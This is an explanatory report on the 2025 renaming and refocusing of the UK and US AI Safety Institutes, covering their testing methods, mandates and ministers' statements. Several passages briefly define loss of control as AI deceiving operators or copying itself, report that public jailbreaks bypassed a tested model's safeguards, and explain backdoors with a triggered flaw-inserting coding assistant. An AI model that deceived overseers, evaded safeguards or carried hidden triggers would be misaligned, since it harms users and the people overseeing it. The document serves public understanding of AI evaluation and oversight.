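# How the UK and US AI Safety Institutes Were Renamed and Refocused in 2025

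## What were the two institutes before 2025?

The UK AI Safety Institute and the US AI Safety Institute were government bodies that tested the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. Both date from the week in November 2023 when the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park. They appear as UK AISI and US AISI in their joint publications from 2024. The UK government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

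The two institutes developed alongside a series of summits. At the first, at Bletchley, 28 countries signed a declaration on the risks of AI. *AI Safety Institute*, by the UK institute's chair, Ian Hogarth (2024), reports that nine companies also agreed there to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. The UK and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Our First Year*, by the UK institute's director and chief technology officer, Ilott and Leung, reports that 16 AI companies committed there to identifying, assessing and managing AI risks. France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit in Paris, a few days before the UK renamed its institute in February 2025.

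### Why governments wanted their own testers

The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce. In the Taskforce's first progress report (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth wrote that when he arrived at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in June 2023, it had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience in the field. The government uses "frontier AI" to mean highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day (Government Office for Science [GO-Science], 2023). The Taskforce's report also called for a neutral third party to test these models, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework".

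The UK institute's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), makes the fuller case. Companies did most evaluations of their own advanced models, with no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Ministers could not write sensible rules for a technology they understood so poorly. Only a government could test for some national security risks, because those tests draw on very sensitive knowledge. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, added in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, that such tests could have legal consequences for private actors.

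A university or charity could in principle have supplied independence and a common standard, but not the secret knowledge. The argument for a government tester therefore relied on national security from the beginning, well before either government put "security" or "standards" in an institute's name.

The founding paper also set much of the vocabulary. An evaluation is a systematic assessment of an AI system's safety-relevant properties: what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures developers build in to stop a model from answering harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that bypasses them. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before a model's release. Misuse means using a model to do harm, for instance to break into a computer network or make a chemical weapon. Loss of control, which can happen without misuse, is the risk that people can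 no longer constrain a system that deceives its operators, copies itself to other machines or adapts to their attempts to intervene.

### The UK institute

The UK institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It was modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic and was meant to have the same agility and delegated authority, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. On 7 September ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce and told Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk. On 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley summit, it became the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's policy teams kept the Taskforce's other two jobs, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities.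 The February 2025 renaming was therefore the third in a year and a half.

The founding paper gave the institute a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" when AI progressed quickly or in ways that nobody had foreseen. Read literally, that is a duty to find things out early and warn people. It leaves the decision about what to do next with ministers and companies. DSIT listed three functions under this mission:

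- **Evaluations** of advanced AI systems, covering their capabilities, their safety and security, and their effects on society.
- **Foundational research** on AI safety, with a preference for topics that companies and universities neglected.
- **Information exchange** among governments, companies, academics and the public, on a voluntary basis. Competition law and trade secrets limit what AI companies can tell one another, and DSIT thought the institute could act as a trusted go-between.

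Early evaluations were to cover four areas. The first was "dual-use" capabilities, which can serve good or bad ends, such as skill in biology, chemistry, hacking and persuasion. The second was societal impacts: psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination and damage to trust in democratic institutions. The third was the strength of safeguards and the protection of model weights, the trained parameters that make a model work. The fourth was loss of control, under which DSIT included the use of AI to build more powerful AI. In the UK government's launch announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers described risks ranging from bias and misinformation to "the most unlikely but extreme risk", humanity losing control of AI completely.

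In the paper, DSIT defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. These harms could be physical, psychological, social or economic. It defined AI security much more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems themselves from attack, theft and leaks. Under these definitions, a terrorist getting a chatbot's help with a nerve agent is a safety problem, while the theft of the chatbot's weights is a security problem. Both kinds of problem were within the institute's scope.

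UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) named misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), societal impacts, autonomous systems and safeguards as the focus of pre-deployment testing. The institute also tested for bias. In one experiment, staff invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model act as a friend and recommend a career to each. When a teenager who liked French and history had affluent parents, the model recommended diplomacy 93% of the time. When the parents were less affluent, it recommended diplomacy 13% of the time and usually suggested becoming a historian.

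Some of the narrowing that people associate with UK AISI's 2025 name had started by autumn 2024, though the institute still covered societal harms. In October, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* included a list of priorities that described the societal work in terms of manipulated beliefs and unsafe AI advice and did not mention bias. The societal impacts team had meanwhile taken on criminal misuse and "social destabilisation". A month later, Ilott and Leung restated the mission as equipping governments with an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI, with particular attention to "the gravest of risks".

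### The US institute

On 30 October 2023, President Biden set out federal policy on AI in *Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023). Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and stifled competition alongside risks to national security. The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, 270 days to produce guidelines for AI developers. According to the law firm Brownstein's chart of the order's deadlines, these were to include guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

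The US Department of Commerce announced the new institute within NIST that same week. Its *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) assigned the institute to support the department's duties under the order. The institute was to evaluate the most advanced models, help develop standards for safety, security and testing, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide test environments for researchers. While the UK had first built a team of researchers to examine models and then looked for ways to share their findings, the US added model testing to an existing standards agency and formed a consortium around it, which had about 280 members a year later by the department's count.

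The institute's own statement of purpose came on 21 May 2024, as the Seoul summit opened. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo published a strategic vision built on two principles, that beneficial AI depends on AI safety and that AI safety depends on science. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* gave the three goals:

- to advance the science of AI safety;
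- to articulate, demonstrate and disseminate the practices of AI safety;
- to support institutions, communities and coordination around AI safety.

The vision covered risks to national security, public safety and individual rights. Including individual rights kept the institute's remit close to the executive order, which addressed discrimination and bias.

A presidential memorandum on AI and national security, dated 24 October 2024, then gave the institute a more specific job. The institute was to run voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models for risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, while the Energy Department handled nuclear risks, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported. The memorandum also made the Commerce Department, through the institute, the government's "primary" contact for private AI developers, as quoted in the Center for Health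 Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). Here too, the security work was growing before the institute was renamed, and under the same president who had signed the broader order.

President Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. This removed the instructions that the Commerce Department had created the institute to support.

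### What a test consisted of

Both institutes depended on AI companies for access to the models they tested. The UK institute relied on promises that developers had made around the Bletchley summit. The US institute announced memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive access to major new models from each company before and after release, and the parties would study together how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work closely with its UK counterpart to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding.

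By November 2024 the UK institute had evaluated 16 models, but it published little about most of them. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* noted that the institute declined to name the models or their makers when it released its first results in May 2024. The best public record of how the testing worked comes from two joint exercises with the US institute in late 2024. These covered Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December.

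Some of the tests were simply question sets, which another AI model usually marked and a human checked. For practical skills the staff turned the model into an agent, which means that they connected it to software through which it could act on a computer. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) set out the procedure:

1. The software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools such as a command line, and a record of every step so far.
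2. The model replies with a command.
3. The software runs the command on an isolated virtual machine and adds the output to the record.
4. The cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or runs out of steps.

Staff first tried this on a practice set of tasks and read the transcripts for faults in the set-up. They fixed these, ran the full set, made more fixes and ran everything again.

The US cyber test used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions in which the player has to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag", in a computer system. The model had ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 solved 18 of the puzzles (45%), compared with 35% for the best of the older models.

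How much does a gap of four puzzles prove? The institutes estimated uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation across tasks by the square root of the number of tasks minus one. For a score of 45% on 40 tasks, that gives

√(0.45 × 0.55) / √39 ≈ 0.08,

or about eight percentage points either way, nearly as much as the gap itself. The puzzle-by-puzzle comparison is firmer. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* adds that o1 solved every puzzle that any of the older models had solved, plus three in cryptography that had defeated them all. Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also read the transcripts and judged how realistic the puzzles were.

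Claude did no better than the best comparison model on the same 40 puzzles, solving 32.5% against 35%, according to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. It did better at improving other machine-learning models, averaging 57% on a scale where 100% is the best human result, against 48% for the best older model. It mostly fell well short of human experts on multiple-choice questions about biological research, but sometimes beat them when the US staff gave it bioinformatics software. The UK institute withheld its biology results.

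The clearest finding was that publicly available jailbreaks could get past the tested version of Claude's safeguards. They succeeded in most cases in the US staff's tests and routinely in the UK staff's. The o1 exercise had no safeguards section, and the institutes received a version of o1 that lacked some of the protections planned for the public release.

Neither exercise had bias, persuasion or the deception of human operators as a headline domain. The tests of software and AI development came closest to addressing loss of control, because they bear on whether AI could speed up the building of more powerful AI. Although both institutes had broad mandates, their joint published work was mostly about capabilities of interest to a security service.

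The scores soon became outdated. Models completed just over 10% of the UK institute's apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and half by the end of 2025, when UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### Testing without a veto

Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. DSIT wrote in the founding paper that the UK institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The joint report on o1 carried a similar disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model was safe or fit for release. The institutes gave Anthropic and OpenAI their findings before launch, but published them four weeks after Claude launched and 13 days after o1 did.

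Outside observers doubted whether voluntary access was deep enough. Anthropic had given the UK institute a near-final version of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred from Anthropic's silence on the details that this access was as shallow as possible, and warned that testers with such limited access could miss abilities that users would later find. Anthropic's silence is weak evidence for that inference. But the institutes themselves conceded that their tests were short and cheap compared with human work on the same tasks, and that the results might understate what the models could do.

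In November 2024, Ilott and Leung wrote that the UK government planned to put its institute on a statutory footing, which they called critical to the "power and independence" it would need. No such law was in force at the end of the year, when the two institutes' mandates were as follows:

| | UK institute, end of 2024 | US institute, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Home | DSIT, a government department | NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency |
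| Purpose | "Minimise surprise" from advances in AI; later, give governments an empirical understanding of its safety | Advance the science of AI safety, spread its practices, support coordination |
| Main work | Evaluations, foundational research, information exchange | Standards and guidelines, evaluations, research with industry |
| Risks in scope | Misuse, societal harms including bias, weak safeguards, loss of control | National security, public safety, individual rights |
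| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary | Voluntary, under non-binding memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Power to block a release | None | None |

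## What did the UK change in February 2025?

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. He made the change by ministerial announcement, so any other changes have to be inferred from four short texts that he and his department published within ten days. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, came out on 14 February and also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. On 24 February Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. His written statement to Parliament that day, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025), covered much of the same ground.

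*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* includes an instruction about which models to test and a warning about losing control of AI, neither of which is in the press release.

| | UK government press release, 14 February | Kyle's speech, 14 February | Kyle's letter, 24 February | Kyle's written statement, 24 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal misuse team | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
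| Testing of models from any source, open or closed | Absent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bias and freedom of speech | The institute "will not focus on" them | Staff "are not" looking into them | The institute "will not focus on" such issues | The work "doesn't centre on" them |
| Old work and new | The work "won't change" | The change matches what people would expect | The change matches public expectations | The name reflects what staff "have always focussed on" |
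| Loss of control | Absent | "Would be catastrophic" | Risks may come "from the models themselves" | Same words as the letter |

### The criminal misuse team and the testing instruction

The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, on crimes and security problems that threaten the public. The main example in the UK government press release was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Ministers had said earlier that month that they would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for this purpose, and the team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI. In Munich, Kyle added that the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove such images, had received four times as many reports of AI-generated abuse material in a year. He also described a fraud in which attackers used live deepfakes to pose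 as bank officials on a video call and stole $25 million.

By October 2024, before the new team was created, the institute's societal impacts team was already looking at how AI could help criminals. The announcement made the subject a higher priority. The AI Security Institute's later research agenda listed criminal misuse with cyber, chemical and biological risks among the most serious emerging risks from AI. When the institute published its approach to AI-enabled crime, it was hiring a lead for the work, along with a scientist and an engineer to build new tests.

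Kyle's announcement removed one everyday harm, bias, from the institute's work but gave it more to do about another, fraud. Fraud is less severe than "the gravest of risks" that Ilott and Leung had singled out three months earlier, so the usual description of the change as a narrowing only partly fits.

His second addition was the instruction to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Anyone can download and run an open model, while a closed one stays on its developer's computers. DSIT had already put open-source systems in scope in the institute's founding paper, so the newer part was "wherever they come from". In the written statement, Kyle credited US companies with leading the way on security risks, then wrote that the UK needed to scrutinise all models regardless of jurisdiction. He named no other country there, but near the start of the Munich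 speech he had used DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open models, as an example of how suddenly AI can advance.

How far staff can carry out the instruction depends partly on whether a model is open or closed. They can test an open model as soon as it is released, whether or not its maker agrees. To test a closed model, at least before release, they need the company's cooperation, and Kyle announced no power to demand access from companies that have made the UK no promises. He told the Munich audience that the testing was neither a barrier to market access nor a "blocker to innovation". He also said that the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly, so outsiders have little means of checking how far the institute has followed the instruction.

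### Defence and cyber partners

Kyle and his department put more emphasis on the institute's partners in defence and national security. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, was to help assess the dual-use scientific abilities of frontier models. The institute would also build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. The press release, the letter and the written statement also name a third partner, the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

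It is unclear how much of this was new. According to the press release, the institute "will also partner" with the defence laboratory, which suggests the partnership had not yet begun. Ten days later, Kyle told Onwurah that the institute would "continue to work closely" with partners across government, and he described its collaboration with the defence laboratory in the present tense. His wording suggests that ministers were drawing attention to links that at least partly existed already.

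DSIT's founding paper used "security" only for the protection of AI systems themselves, but in 2025 Kyle used it in the ordinary government sense of protecting the country from its enemies and the public from criminals. Under the paper's definitions, most of what he listed was safety work, because chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse images all involve harm that people might do with AI.

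Much of the institute's work stayed the same, though the change from "safety" to "security" in its name could be read as a move to a different field. Hogarth, still the institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". He was right about much of the subject matter, but in 2023 the institute's parent department would have called most of it safety.

### Had bias ever been a large part of the work?

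The UK government press release excludes bias from the institute's focus but also includes Kyle's assurance that the institute's work "won't change". Both can be true only if staff had never spent much time on bias. Kyle suggested this in the written statement, where he wrote that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit".

Freedom of speech was the part of Kyle's exclusion that the institute had never set out to work on. DSIT's founding paper did not list freedom of speech among its evaluation priorities. The closest items were large-scale disinformation campaigns and AI's effects on democracy.

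DSIT had listed bias under societal impacts in the institute's founding paper, and planned to build on the work of outside bodies in that area, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. At the launch in November 2023, the UK government also suggested that the institute might provide tools to analyse training data for bias.

The institute also did and published some of this research itself. UK AISI's February 2024 paper on its approach included a case study on bias, along with one on misuse and one on autonomous systems. Besides the career-advice experiment with invented teenagers, staff repeated a 2023 study of image generators by Bianchi and colleagues, giving the same prompts to a wider range of newer models and taking the first 12 images from each. The newer models made better pictures, but the stereotypes persisted. In some cases the prompt "a poor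 white person" still produced mostly non-white faces.

After that, bias received less attention. In the same paper, staff wrote that they would build on the bias work with a particular focus on psychological and epistemic impacts, meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. A few days earlier, *Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) had announced that the societal work would be led by Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, whose background suits that focus. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, announced the first technical results from its model tests, which covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems. By October, bias was no longer on the list of priorities.

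Bias was a named part of the institute's job and briefly a visible one. Judging by what the institute published, though, it was never a large part, and work on it had declined well before Kyle ruled it out. The published record is incomplete, because the institute kept many of its results private. Still, "won't change" looks close to accurate as a description of what staff were doing in early 2025.

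The assurance that the institute's work would not change is misleading as a description of its mandate. Its founding paper had left it free to return to bias at any time, but on 14 February a minister said it would not. LBC's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* contrasted the assurance with the exclusion of bias, and quoted Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objecting to the exclusion.

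A later minister's account also fits poorly with Kyle's claim that the priorities had always been the same. In evidence transcribed in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Onwurah, who was sitting in as a guest, that the name reflected an institute which "increasingly concentrated its work" on national security as well as safety. This implies that the focus grew over time, but his wording is weak evidence because he was relaying second-hand information about a decision made before he became minister.

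The texts also leave unclear exactly which issues were excluded. Kyle wrote to Onwurah of "issues such as" bias or freedom of speech. In 2023, psychological harm, manipulation and loss of privacy were grouped with bias under societal impacts. The four texts mention none of these three, either as work to keep or as work to drop.

### Where the work on bias went

In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle said his department was dealing with bias in other ways, including through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and work on AI assurance.

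The Challenge was a grant scheme the department launched in 2023 with Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. According to DSIT's *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), the scheme provided a little over £465,000 for four projects and ended in March 2025. It had only weeks left to run when Kyle pointed the committee to it.

DSIT reported that all four teams found some bias. One team, from the company Coefficient Systems, made sets of CVs that differed only in the applicant's name, then asked language models to rank them for four jobs, 200 times per job for each model. One model tended to favour women for a human-resources post and men for a software-engineering post. The other three teams studied predictions about university students, software that judges the mood of financial text, and early warnings of cardiac arrest in hospitals.

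The CV test resembles the institute's career-advice experiment, but it was run by grant-holders, who studied particular uses of AI. The institute had access to unreleased frontier models, and DSIT's account contains no sign that the grant-holders did.

AI assurance means measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and communicating the result, somewhat like auditing a company's accounts. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published that September, is mainly a plan to expand the private market for these services. Ministers promised a consortium to lay the foundations of an assurance profession, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. They also promised an £11 million fund for new ways to identify and address the risks of highly capable AI. The roadmap mentions bias mostly as an example of what a firm might audit. The listed actions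 would make a bias audit easier to buy but would not require one.

In November 2025 an MP asked whether AI developers should have to disclose the biases they discover. Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that existing rules applied, including data protection and equality law, and referred to the Challenge in the past tense. He described the institute's role as assessing safeguards and suggesting ways to reduce risks to national security. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that most of the relevant regulators judge a system's compliance with the law after its release.

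None of this was a transfer of the institute's bias work. Kyle was listing activities that had run alongside the institute. The Challenge dated from 2023, as did DSIT's interest in assurance, which it had mentioned in the founding paper. Neither Kyle nor Narayan named a public body that would test frontier models for bias before release, which the institute had been able to do.

### Loss of control

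Kyle kept the study of what all four texts describe as the most serious risks, and in Munich he justified it with the institute's own results. He said that in 2024 AI models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions, and that every model the institute had tested was vulnerable to attacks that got around the model's safeguards.

The texts differ on whether loss of control still counted among the serious risks. The press release gives weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as examples, all of which involve a person using AI to do harm. Loss of control, one of the four areas for early testing in 2023, is not among them. Someone who read only the press release could reasonably conclude that the UK had narrowed its safety institute's work to crime and weapons.

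But Kyle had spoken at length about loss of control that same day. He told the conference that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". He said that losing control of advanced systems would be "catastrophic", particularly if they were artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

Kyle made the point again in the letter, citing the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The institute provides the report's secretariat. Kyle wrote that risks might come from malicious people misusing models but also "from the models themselves", and that nobody yet knew their full extent. The same passage is in the written statement, where he added that the institute would be "critical to this mission".

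This is enough to reject the claim that the UK abandoned safety in February 2025, if safety means concern about AI that escapes human control. The claim depends on one text that omitted the subject, and Kyle, the minister responsible, raised it the same day and twice more in writing. One can still argue that the government gave criminal misuse priority over loss of control. Criminal misuse got a new team and a partner ministry, while Kyle spoke strongly about loss of control towards the end of a speech but attached no new team or instruction to it. His language also softened after that speech, in which he said loss of control "must be avoided at all costs". In his later letter, he wrote that the government "must consider the possibility" of risks from the models.

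Ministers' later summaries vary in the same way. In *AI Security Institute*, a House of Lords written answer from October 2025, Lloyd (2025) included autonomous systems among the risks the institute studies. A month later, Narayan mentioned only national security in his reply about bias. The institute's research since then is a better guide to its priorities than any of these lists.

### The mission statement

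The institute's official mission has also changed, though most of the rewriting came before the new name. The AI Safety Institute's *About us* page used the founding paper's promise to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity". By November 2024, Ilott and Leung were describing the mission as giving governments "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". The current mission, on the AI Security Institute's *About us* page, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The institute also conducts research and develops and tests ways to reduce those risks, according to the same page. Its main GOV.UK page, which now places it in the Cabinet Office, has the same text.

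The change from "the UK and humanity" to "governments" is the biggest of these edits, and it was made at least three months before Kyle went to Munich. It defined more clearly whom the institute serves, but it also made failure harder to spot. If a new model has a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw, an institute meant to minimise surprise has clearly fallen short, but one meant to improve governments' understanding can still say that it helped.

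The later edit replaced "the safety of advanced AI systems" with "the risks posed by advanced AI", which dropped the word "safety" but kept almost all of its meaning. If anything, the sentence about mitigations describes a more active body than the earlier mission of preventing surprise did, although DSIT had planned research on mitigations from the beginning.

The mission's current wording covers both loss of control and bias, since advanced AI poses both risks. Only ministers' statements exclude bias, so a later minister could reverse the exclusion without rewording the mission.

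## What did the US change in June 2025?

On 3 June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks and describes the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". The list makes the American change easier to check than the British one in February, when Kyle renamed the UK institute while his department insisted that its work would stay the same.

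Lutnick did not say when the change would take effect. A week later, NIST's acting director, Burkhardt, still wrote of "plans to reform" the institute in *NIST Announcements* (2025). NIST has since added a note to an old press release, and the note dates the change to June 2025. The center remained part of NIST, as the institute had been.

### The draft name

Shortly before the announcement, officials apparently planned to keep "safety" in the name. Axios reported in *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (May 2025) that two people familiar with the matter expected that name within days. One source had seen an early draft of the press release, which had the agency keeping largely the same responsibilities, including its work with other countries.

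ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that Lutnick told an awards ceremony on 27 May that people wanted a place to go and ask "Is this a safe model?" He added that the government was "not going to regulate it". A week later, he used the word "safety" in his statement only as part of the institute's old name.

Anonymous sources and an early draft are thin evidence, and they don't show who removed the word "safety" or why. They do suggest that officials could imagine the same body doing much the same work as a "safety" center. At least one outside group, the advocacy organization Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That phrase describes the center's model testing well but several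 other items on Lutnick's list poorly.

### The six tasks

The list is best compared with the strategic vision that Raimondo published in May 2024. Besides the vision's three goals, the Commerce Department announced that the institute would test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks", write guidelines on evaluations and on reducing risks, and carry out technical research. It would also work with industry, civil society and other countries.

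| Task in June 2025 | Nearest item in the 2024 vision | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Guidelines on evaluations and on reducing risks | Narrowed |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations that focus on "demonstrable risks" | Tests of advanced models for "potential and emerging risks" | Kept, with a narrower focus |
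| Assess US and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and international competition | None | New |
| Look for backdoors, security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems | None | New |
| Develop and run evaluations with defense, intelligence and other agencies | National coordination on AI safety | Kept, for government partners |
| Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation and ensure US dominance of AI standards | A global network of safety institutes | New |
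| None | The science of AI safety, as a goal | Dropped |
| None | Public safety and individual rights | Dropped |
| None | Work with civil society | Dropped |

NIST routinely develops guidelines and voluntary standards. A voluntary standard is an agreed technical specification, such as one for how to run a test and report the result. Companies don't have to follow it, but a customer can require it in a contract and a government can require it in its purchasing rules.

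The subject of the guidelines narrowed. Lutnick wanted them to "measure and improve the security of AI systems", but he did not define security. A guideline on how to stop a chatbot from helping with a nerve agent would fall within the task if NIST's staff read the word as Kyle did in Munich, but not if they read it as DSIT did in 2023, to mean only the protection of AI systems themselves.

Lutnick changed the institute's testing work least, leaving the most security-focused part of its old job almost intact. President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 had already set out the voluntary, unclassified tests, the three named risks and the institute's role as primary contact for AI developers.

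Lutnick did not specify that the center should test models before their release, which matters for the summit pledges. The 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic provided for access both before and after release, but the center could carry out the task as he wrote it by examining only models already on the market.

The word "unclassified" also limits what the center can do by itself. Staff can ask a model questions about chemistry without secret material. But to judge whether its answers would really help someone build a weapon, they may need to know which steps most people fail at, and governments tend to keep that secret. This makes the task of coordinating with other agencies more important. Lutnick listed the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and the intelligence agencies as partners for developing and running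 evaluations. The institute had worked this way before, as when National Security Agency experts read the transcripts of its cyber tests on o1. The six tasks include no partners outside government except private developers and evaluators.

### Rivals, backdoors and foreign rules

Some of the new tasks concern other countries' AI. Lutnick asked the center to compare the capabilities of US and "adversary" systems, track the adoption of foreign systems, and assess the state of international competition. Comparing capabilities may involve the same measurements as safety testing. For example, a score on a set of hacking puzzles can be used to judge how dangerous a model is or how far ahead its makers are. But tracking adoption and assessing competition are closer to market research or intelligence analysis than to anything in the 2024 vision.

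The other new task was to look for security vulnerabilities and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, including backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behavior built into a model and triggered by a particular input. For example, a coding assistant might write sound software unless the user mentions a certain company, in which case it inserts a flaw. Backdoors are harder for testers to detect than ordinary dangerous abilities because the model behaves normally until they happen to enter the trigger.

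Lutnick limited that search to adversaries' systems, without naming any country. Elsewhere in the statement he wrote of finding "vulnerabilities and threats" in systems from the US and abroad, so American models are not exempt from scrutiny. Still, his emphasis differs from Kyle's, because he singled out adversaries' systems, while the UK institute's instruction was to test models wherever they come from.

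The biggest change from 2024 is the center's task of representing US interests abroad. When Raimondo published the strategic vision, she also announced a network of safety institutes, building on existing work with the UK, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European AI Office. She wanted societies that respect human rights, rather than their rivals, to write the rules for AI, and she saw allied governments as partners in that work. Lutnick instead told the center to guard American technology against foreign regulation he considered unnecessary and to secure "U.S. dominance" of international standards.

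The center now has to measure the dangers of American models and also argue abroad against burdensome regulation of them. These duties can conflict, because a finding of serious danger would strengthen the case for regulation. The conflict is less severe than it would be at a regulator, because the center cannot block a release and different people could handle the two duties. The new wording did not end international work, and NIST has since announced a joint exercise between CAISI and the UK institute.

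### What Lutnick left out

The 2024 vision was based on the idea that beneficial AI depends on AI safety. In June 2025 Lutnick replaced this with "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems". Three of the earlier commitments also disappeared: advancing the science of AI safety, protecting public safety and individual rights, and working with civil society. Two tasks that the Commerce Department set when it founded the institute in 2023 are also missing: standards for authenticating AI-generated content and test environments for researchers.

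Lutnick did not mention bias, which is weaker than Kyle's announcement that the UK institute would not focus on it. The practical difference is probably small, because the US institute's link to discrimination and individual rights had come from Biden's executive order, which Trump rescinded in January, and from the 2024 vision, which Lutnick's list now replaced.

Lutnick complained that for too long "censorship and regulations" were used "under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". This is hard to defend as a description of the institute, because its agreements were not binding and it had no power to stop a release. He then gave national security as the reason for the center's own evaluations of AI capabilities.

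### What counts as a "demonstrable risk"?

Lutnick told the center to evaluate capabilities that "may pose risks to national security", and to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". His examples do not include nuclear weapons, as one would expect, because Biden's memorandum had left nuclear risks to the Energy Department. The everyday crimes that Kyle asked the UK institute to work on, such as fraud and the making of child abuse images, would be hard to fit under national security.

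Loss of control is not on the list either. Whether it could be depends on what "demonstrable" means, which Lutnick did not explain.

On a strict reading, a risk is demonstrable only if it has already caused harm somewhere. That would rule out loss of control in the full sense, but it would also conflict with Lutnick's own examples. The institutes' 2024 tests measured what models could do, and testers asked models about chemistry without waiting for a chemical attack.

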